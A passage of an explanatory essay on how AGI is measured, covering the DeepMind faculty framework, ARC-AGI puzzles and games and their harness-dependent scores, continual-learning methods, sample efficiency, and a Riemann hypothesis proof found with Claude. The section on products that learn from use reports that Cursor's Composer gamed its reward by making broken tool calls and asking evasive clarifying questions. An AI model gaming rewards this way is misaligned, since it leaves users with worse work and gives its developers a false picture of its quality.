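The formula breaks down for scores of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16 rather than 0, but that figure is an artefact of the replacement value. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a replacement of one thousandth would give about 31, and one billionth would give about 8. The overall measure is less sensitive to the replacement, and GPT-5's result falls only from 24 to about 22 if the zero counts as a true zero.

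As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, depending on the version, which is closer to 24 than to 57. But there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match, and specialised systems have since passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Strict averages also give odd results for people, which is a more serious problem. A deaf adult might score zero in auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then make their general intelligence score zero. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, the best-known patient in memory research, could no longer form new memories of events. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he could not live on his own. Whether one zero should make the total zero depends on which abilities general intelligence requires, and that can't be determined by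 any averaging formula. For most purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than any total.

### Measuring against a sample of people

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, keeps the scores for different abilities separate and compares systems with real adults instead of an ideal one. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing a habitual response. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

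Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

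Most people would fail the middle standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still a minority. A system could therefore fail this standard even if its abilities were no more uneven than an ordinary adult's.

In their framework, DeepMind's researchers call for private test items, so that no system has seen them in training, and for independent checks of both the tasks and the results. They also recommend testing each faculty in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. They think there are large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The profiles they published are of hypothetical systems, so the framework is still a plan for measuring AGI.

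They chose to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Learning a rule from a few pictures

A broad set of tests can still reward a system for what it already knows. Chollet's ARC puzzles instead test how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

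Suppose that, in three example pairs of grids, the hole in every hollow grey shape is filled in red, while solid shapes stay the same. The solver then receives a grid with two hollow shapes and one solid shape and must give the colour of every cell in the answer. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task has its own rule, and knowing many facts does not help.

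The first version of ARC-AGI dates from 2019. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, OpenAI's o3 achieved a breakthrough score on it about five years later, in December 2024. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 three months after that. In a human study described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people without special training solved every task in the new version. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. It came from an NVIDIA team that had fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, and it beat much larger and more expensive models.

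Much of the progress since then has come from what *ARC Prize 2025* calls refinement loops. The system proposes a rule, often as a short program, runs it on the example pairs, looks at where the output is wrong and tries again. The examples provide a built-in check, since a rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. Most problems outside such puzzles lack a check this reliable, so success on the puzzles may not carry over to them.

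*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition solved more than 85 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen's entry came first with 91.25 per cent. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms these results and adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The winning score was 67 percentage points higher than the year before.

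### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in late March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid and can take a few actions, but receives no rules or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

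To set a baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with the baseline, so a program that wins only after trying everything scores poorly.

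According to ARC Prize, humans can solve all of the games, but this does not mean that every player solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. A score of 100 per cent is therefore well above a typical person's.

Language models did very badly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, and ARC Prize found three systematic patterns of error when it examined 160 runs by the two models, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's researchers later read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and agreed that the model did not look very bright, but they blamed much of its confusion on the harness.

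The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which included the model's early discoveries about the game. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

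OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but the result supports it. Memory settings alone made a threefold difference, and the company uses these settings in its own products. They do not explain the whole gap, since the model still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester when using them.

### One model, two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacting long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning setting.

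| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

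The two famous scores, 62.7 and 99.9, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort settings. On the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons, although for some reason it was higher with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

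If the "none" setting in that row really turns off the hidden reasoning, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain at that setting must come from how it manages the game's history. ARC Prize cannot check this because it does not see the hidden state that the adapter passes along.

Headlines often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still an eightfold rise in a few months, and better memory settings cannot explain it.

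Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* add that the adapter is proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and neither preserved reasoning nor compaction gives the model any information about the games. The 62.7 per cent score shows how well Astra performs when it has to write down everything it will need, as someone with severe amnesia might.

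On the Standard harness, Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of two moving parts. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, but it found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

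The number of actions measures how much experience a system needs with a game, which is close to what Chollet means by efficient learning, but it leaves out computation. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while a full run by Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize counts these results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

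OpenAI states that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI based on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range. Their rules never change, chance plays no role and every level has a definite goal, whereas much of life involves deciding which goals are worth pursuing and coping with events that follow no fixed rule. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the results.

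### Results since October

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. By the time ARC Prize published its annual results on 4 December, it had become the first model to score 100 per cent with an adapter, Faisal reports. It scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent.

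| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows an even wider gap than the OpenAI models, so the effect is not limited to one company's software. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2 per cent on the Standard harness while keeping only the notes it wrote, which also weakens the idea that high scores can come entirely from the harness.

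Smaller systems have improved too. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, although the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. An earlier prize-winning entry by the team ran a 27-billion-parameter model on local hardware and let it write its own code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-designed tools made the results worse.

### What a pass or a failure can prove

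A single failure at a task most people can do is enough to refute the claim that a system fully matches human ability, however well it does elsewhere. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is such a failure, and so were the scores below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which ordinary people could play.

A low score is evidence that a system lacks an ability only if the system itself caused the failure and people can do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was partly caused by a harness that kept deleting its thoughts, so it was a misleading measure of the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48 out of 100 on ARC-AGI-3, so a score of 60 is better than the human average despite being well below the maximum.

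A pass is harder to interpret because developers can prepare for a test. Four leading AI companies reported ARC scores in their model documentation in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, so the scores mattered to them. Keeping test items private stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar tasks. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of such training in that year's results. The testing software gives models the coloured grids as numbers, and some models' reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

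Narrow systems can also get respectable scores. The Tiny Recursive Model has only seven million parameters and cannot hold a conversation, yet it scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to fit the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Nobody would call either system generally intelligent, so ability at these puzzles is not the same as general intelligence.

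Astra's result is stronger evidence than theirs, because the same model also writes software and does research mathematics. The result also counts against Chollet's old comparison with a look-up table. A table of stored situations would help little in a hidden game with unfamiliar rules, unless the training data included very similar games. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to rule that out.

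A model's scores on a new kind of test are hardest to explain away when the test first appears, before any developer has had time to train for it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. Models that finish training before then will not have been trained on those tasks.

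## Learning after training

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people do, but its weights did not change. What it learned was stored in its notes and in the context that the harness preserved. Unlike a new employee, a deployed language model does not get slightly better at its job from one week to the next, which is also why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a model that improves after a correction loses that improvement once the correction is no longer in its context. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that Claude seems to remember its users only because it keeps information from chats in a separate database.

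### A note and a skill

Suppose a law firm uses a language model to draft letters. A partner points out that the firm writes "agreement", never "contract". One line in a file fixes this, as long as the software running the model adds that line to the context every time. Then the partner complains that the model's settlement letters concede too much too early. Adding "Do not concede too early" to the file would be correct but almost useless, because the hard part is telling when it is too early. A junior lawyer learns this over dozens of negotiations by watching how the other side responds, and could not write most of it down.

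The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point in June 2025 with an analogy to saxophone lessons. Pupils normally learn by playing, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. He argued that no pupil would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

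The contrast is less sharp for a language model, because pretraining has already given it many skills and a note may be enough to call up the right one. A file can also contain a program that carries out a procedure. Notes work least well when the model does not yet have the skill and nobody can put it into words. Even simple feedback can be ambiguous. A partner who asks for a shorter letter may mean only this letter, all letters to this client, or all letters.

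### Why new training damages old abilities

The obvious way for a model to keep learning after deployment is to continue training it on the data it processes in use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989, and it persists in large language models.

A network with two weights can show the mechanism. It takes two inputs and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Earlier training set both weights to 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training on both examples together would find them, but the new example alone carries no information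 about the old one.

A language model uses the same weights for many purposes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89 per cent. A larger model may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study in which larger language models forgot more.

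A model may retain information about a fact it seems to have forgotten. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training models from the Qwen3 family on twenty facts in sequence. In some cases a model stopped using an earlier fact in its answers but still assigned it a raised probability. A long series of updates may also harm later learning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) argues that accumulated updates change how effectively a model learns from subsequent ones.

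IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the traditional remedies into three families. Dynamic architectures add new capacity for new skills. Replay mixes old examples with new ones, which would solve the two-weight problem, but the store of material to rehearse grows with everything the model learns. Regularisation discourages changes to important weights. The best-known version, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, minimises

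L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is a weight's value before the update, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, a penalty as strong as the new loss would stop w₁ at 2. The network would then answer 2 where it should answer 3, and 3 where it should answer 2. It forgets less because it learns less, and most later methods try to escape this trade-off.

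### Storing lessons outside the network

Leaving the weights unchanged avoids forgetting altogether. With retrieval, the harness searches a store of documents or notes for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the context. Transformer reports that this method, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, is now in general use, for instance when ChatGPT searches the web.

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) tests whether an agent with frozen weights can learn this way. After each task, the system turns the feedback into short written lessons, which it retrieves when they are relevant. The baseline used retrieval without learning anything new. When the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline's. When it received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that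 the baseline never solved.

That is a large gain without any training, although 62 of those tasks were still unsolved. The lessons also worked with other models, so a company could keep them when it changed supplier. But a lesson helps only if the search finds it and the model can apply it. A correct solution supplied after the fact is also more like the note about "agreement" than a lawyer's sense of timing.

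### Changing a small part of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together contain about 65,500, or 0.4 per cent as many. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini models in this way.

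LoRA greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training but does much less to prevent forgetting. In the trivia experiment, the score on the separate questions still fell by 71 per cent. LoRA's addition to the model is small, but it applies to every token the model processes, whatever the subject.

Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to confine each change to the relevant subject. Lin and colleagues replaced one of their model's 22 feed-forward layers with a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer selects the slots whose keys match best and adds up their weighted values. Training all the selected slots still caused forgetting, because some of them served general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

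score = (slot's share of accesses in the new batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 1 per cent of the new accesses but was used in every background batch scores zero, because log 1 is zero. A slot that receives only 0.1 per cent of the accesses but was used in nine background batches scores 0.0046, so it ranks higher. At each step, training changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the separate questions fell by only 11 per cent.

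Most existing models do not have such a table. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers of a finished model with half a billion parameters with memory tables, then trained the tables on general conversations to repair the damage. The altered model learned new facts with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning made its predictions on school mathematics worse. A new rule for choosing slots worked better than the original on one set of questions but slightly worse on another, so the best rule seems to depend on the material. Both studies used small models and tested factual knowledge, so they do not show whether the method can add a skill.

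### Models that write their own lessons

A model learns little from reading a text once. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists its implications and then trains on the list. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers when the model no longer has access to the passage. The paper's results below are for a model with seven billion parameters.

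| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Similarly, in the study of Qwen3 models, varied examples helped the models use a new fact more than repetition did. After reinforcement learning, the small model also wrote slightly better lessons for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 did, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong.

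When SEAL learned passages one after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. The method is also slow, because judging each list means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five lists each would take two to three hours if run in sequence. Each passage also needs ready-made questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a January 2026 follow-up, describes both its own system and SEAL as constrained versions of the idea. Both systems can choose only training data and settings, though in principle a model could also rewrite its memory or harness.

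Test-time training instead changes the weights temporarily, by training the model briefly on a task's examples before it answers. For an ARC puzzle, software can create more examples by rotating and reflecting the original ones. In the SEAL study, a model with one billion parameters solved none of the selected ARC puzzles when it only had the examples in its context. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time when it trained with settings it chose itself, and 72.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on how to choose them. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a recipe designed by people could solve them. It shows that a model can learn more from a few examples by updating its weights than by having them in its context, at least if the model is very small. But if each task gets its own temporary weights, the model can't carry over what it learned to the next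 task.

### Memory that changes while the model reads

Google's Titans design puts a small network inside the model as a long-term memory and keeps training it during use. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return the value when given the key. In simplified form, the update is

Mₜ = αMₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖Mₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ‖²

where α controls how much old content survives and η is the size of the learning step. If the memory already returns nearly the right value, the gradient is close to zero and little new goes in. A surprising token causes a larger change. The main network stays frozen.

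*Nested Learning* (2025) extends this to several speeds. Some feed-forward blocks update often as the model processes text, and others update rarely. When a fast block overwrites information, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back. The paper's demonstration model, Hope, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it learns.

In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, a language from New Guinea, from material in their context. Ordinary in-context learning worked when the model studied only one language. When it studied the two in sequence, its performance fell to roughly the level it had from pretraining alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

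Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say in *Introducing Nested Learning* that Hope handles long contexts better than the leading existing models. Their chart of these results leaves out ordinary transformers, but the paper includes one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when small models had to find a random identifier in a long text, or the right entry among many similar ones.

| Model | Identifier, 4,000 tokens | Identifier, 16,000 tokens | Similar entries, 4,000 tokens | Similar entries, 16,000 tokens |
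|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.0 | 40.8 | 79.4 | 61.4 |
| Transformer attention with Hope's multi-speed blocks | 76.8 | 42.4 | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Titans | 74.2 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 73.2 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 14.8 |

Hope beat the transformer at finding a simple pass-key in 16,000 tokens, scoring 100 per cent against 79.8. On these harder tests it did better than Titans but worse than the transformer, because attention keeps every token while a memory of fixed size has to compress them. Adding the new blocks to attention made little difference to the results. Hope, which Google calls a proof of concept, also starts each text with its memory in the same learned state, so lasting learning would require someone to save the changed memory and decide whose experience goes into it.

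### Products that learn from use

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (May 2026) found that commercial assistants still overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen and rely on the context for memory. It proposes a cycle modelled on sleep, in which the model collects facts and corrections in its context by day and trains on them at night, using made-up conversations of the kind the user is likely to have next.

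Some reasons for keeping a model's weights frozen have little to do with forgetting. *Learning on the Job* points out that every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that customers trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today, and a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Malicious users could also teach it bad behaviour.

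The coding company Cursor is an exception. Its autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains new versions on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar system for Composer, the company's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The system collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and checks the result for regressions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent.

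Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so it began making broken calls when it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize code it had not written. Cursor corrected both problems, but a fully automatic learner would have kept these behaviors.

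*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, so a competitive product can learn from use. But Composer still does not learn as an employee does. The signal is noisy and needs large batches, so one user's correction has almost no effect, and the model may never learn a lesson that applies only to one company's code. Cursor is looking into versions for particular organisations.

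### Whether a model has to learn on the job

Patel regards the missing ability as a central gap, but he begins *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* with the opposing case. Employees often need six months to become productive, but a model might keep six months of experience in its context. On this view, the inefficient training happens only once, its cost is spread over billions of sessions, and the relevant measure is how quickly the model learns within a session.

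Fitting six months of an office worker's text into a model's context may be nearly feasible. If the worker reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day, 125 working days come to about 6 million words, or 8 million tokens. Some current models have million-token contexts, an eighth of that length. Screenshots and video would take far more tokens. Models may also use such a long context badly. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that quality can fall when a model is given longer contexts than it was trained on.

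Patel also objects to relying on the context because a store of raw experience from millions of users cannot grow for ever, and because people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computation goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from it. He also doubts that more training before release can replace experience. Reinforcement learning works best when thousands of copies can attempt the same task in identical conditions. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case, and the result may take months to arrive.

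Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, a model that imitates text has no goal in the world and gets no feedback afterward on whether its answer was right. Sutton also thinks the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so the system has to learn the particulars of its situation as it goes. In an essay from the same year, he and David Silver of Google DeepMind called for agents that learn from long streams of their own experience and get rewards from the environment.

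Reinforcement learning in post-training partly addresses this, but it stops when the model is released, so Sutton's point about particulars still applies. Patel is less dismissive of language models than Sutton and wants what they learn in use to be added to their weights.

Others expect existing methods to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, believes that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims less, that models could transform the world without learning that way. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Researchers were still describing models' weights as frozen in the summer of 2026, which counts against Douglas's prediction unless memory kept in the context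 qualifies as a solution.

Frequent retraining can also partly substitute for learning after training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so adding a public fact or correcting a common mistake need not take years. But a law firm's private experience would not normally belong in a model that the firm's competitors also use.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as learning. Morris and colleagues' definition does not require a system's weights to change, and Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed. No comparable test has covered a model's work over months in one job.

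### How much data a learner needs

Patel's argument depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words by the age of four. The essay calls this a gross overestimate and estimates that the real number is 10 to 100 times smaller. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a language model trained on 20 trillion tokens has received about 15 trillion words, roughly 150,000 times the child's upper limit. With the essay's lower estimates, the ratio is between 1.5 million and 15 million.

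The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because no four-year-old knows tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages. An adult who took in 30,000 words a day for 25 years would have taken in about 270 million. A thousand such adults with different specialities would total 270 billion, still only about a fiftieth of the model's 15 trillion. Transformer suggests that models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. At the same rate, that many adults would have taken in 27 trillion words, which would close the gap. But nobody has measured how many people it would take, and people's knowledge overlaps a great deal. Breadth therefore explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it, since a model also needs a lot of text to learn one subject well.

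A child also has other sources of information. It sees the cup while someone says "cup", and it can ask for the cup and find out whether the listener understood. Blind children learn language too, so vision is not essential, but touch, action and conversation may each reduce the number of words a learner needs to encounter.

The other common explanation is that evolution has already done a child's pretraining, over hundreds of millions of years of selection. *AI Learning Efficiency* replies that the human genome contains only about 700 megabytes, which must also describe the rest of the body, and that it can't contain any particular language. The genome therefore can't hold anything like a trained model's weights, but it could hold a very good learning method, since an algorithm can fit in a few megabytes. If so, evolution explains why children learn so efficiently, but the models are still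 inefficient. It also suggests that there is a better method for engineers to find.

The same essay claims that the approach behind language models is fundamentally incompatible with learning a language from only millions of tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests something close to this. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. On the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, the first winning design beat models trained on trillions of words. It was a transformer, but it learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The best entry of 2024 combined the two objectives.

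So a transformer can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. However, the 2023 winner went over its text hundreds of times, and the organisers later set a limit of ten passes. Entries that imitated childhood by moving from easy texts to hard ones mostly gained little, and in 2024 no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. The small models also lack the knowledge and reasoning of large ones. Large models seem to need most of the 20 trillion tokens for that knowledge and reasoning, so a child is a better benchmark for learning to speak than for everything else a language model does.

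### What more reinforcement learning costs

Developers can compensate for low sample efficiency with more training, as long as they can afford it. In 2025, Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, estimated from published performance curves that ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning improved results about as much as letting the model use three times as much computation to answer. At that rate, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation is worth about a thousandfold increase in answering computation. Ord equated that improvement with the step from one GPT generation to the next.

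Developers could afford the first millionfold increase because reinforcement learning had started at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. By late 2025, some were spending similar amounts on both, so another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training. Ord calculated that, for a model like xAI's Grok 4, which trained in a data centre with 200,000 processors, this increase would take a million such data centres and five years of the world's electricity production.

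This rules out reaching AGI by repeating the last scale-up with the same methods. It is weaker evidence about progress in general, because Ord extrapolated from a few curves, mostly for mathematics problems, and a more efficient algorithm would change the slope. Developers can also improve the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from, as OpenAI's falling prediction error shows. However, some skills depend on slow, unrepeatable events such as court cases, and more computation would not provide more of these events to learn from.

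## What systems in use have done

Practice is plentiful in mathematics, because a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and a computer can check every attempt. Language models had their most striking successes of 2026 in mathematics. Those successes test a common form of the next-token argument, that a system trained to continue text can only recombine what the text already contains.

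### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A function called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a given limit. For a limit of one million, it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498, an error of about 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 in this case.

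Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have extended the function to every complex number except 1. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note on the work, which took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge modelled the argument on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, which involves counting the points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every point, as are its first several derivatives. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every point is a zero of multiplicity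 at least m, there are at most D/m points. With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, for example, there are at most 100.

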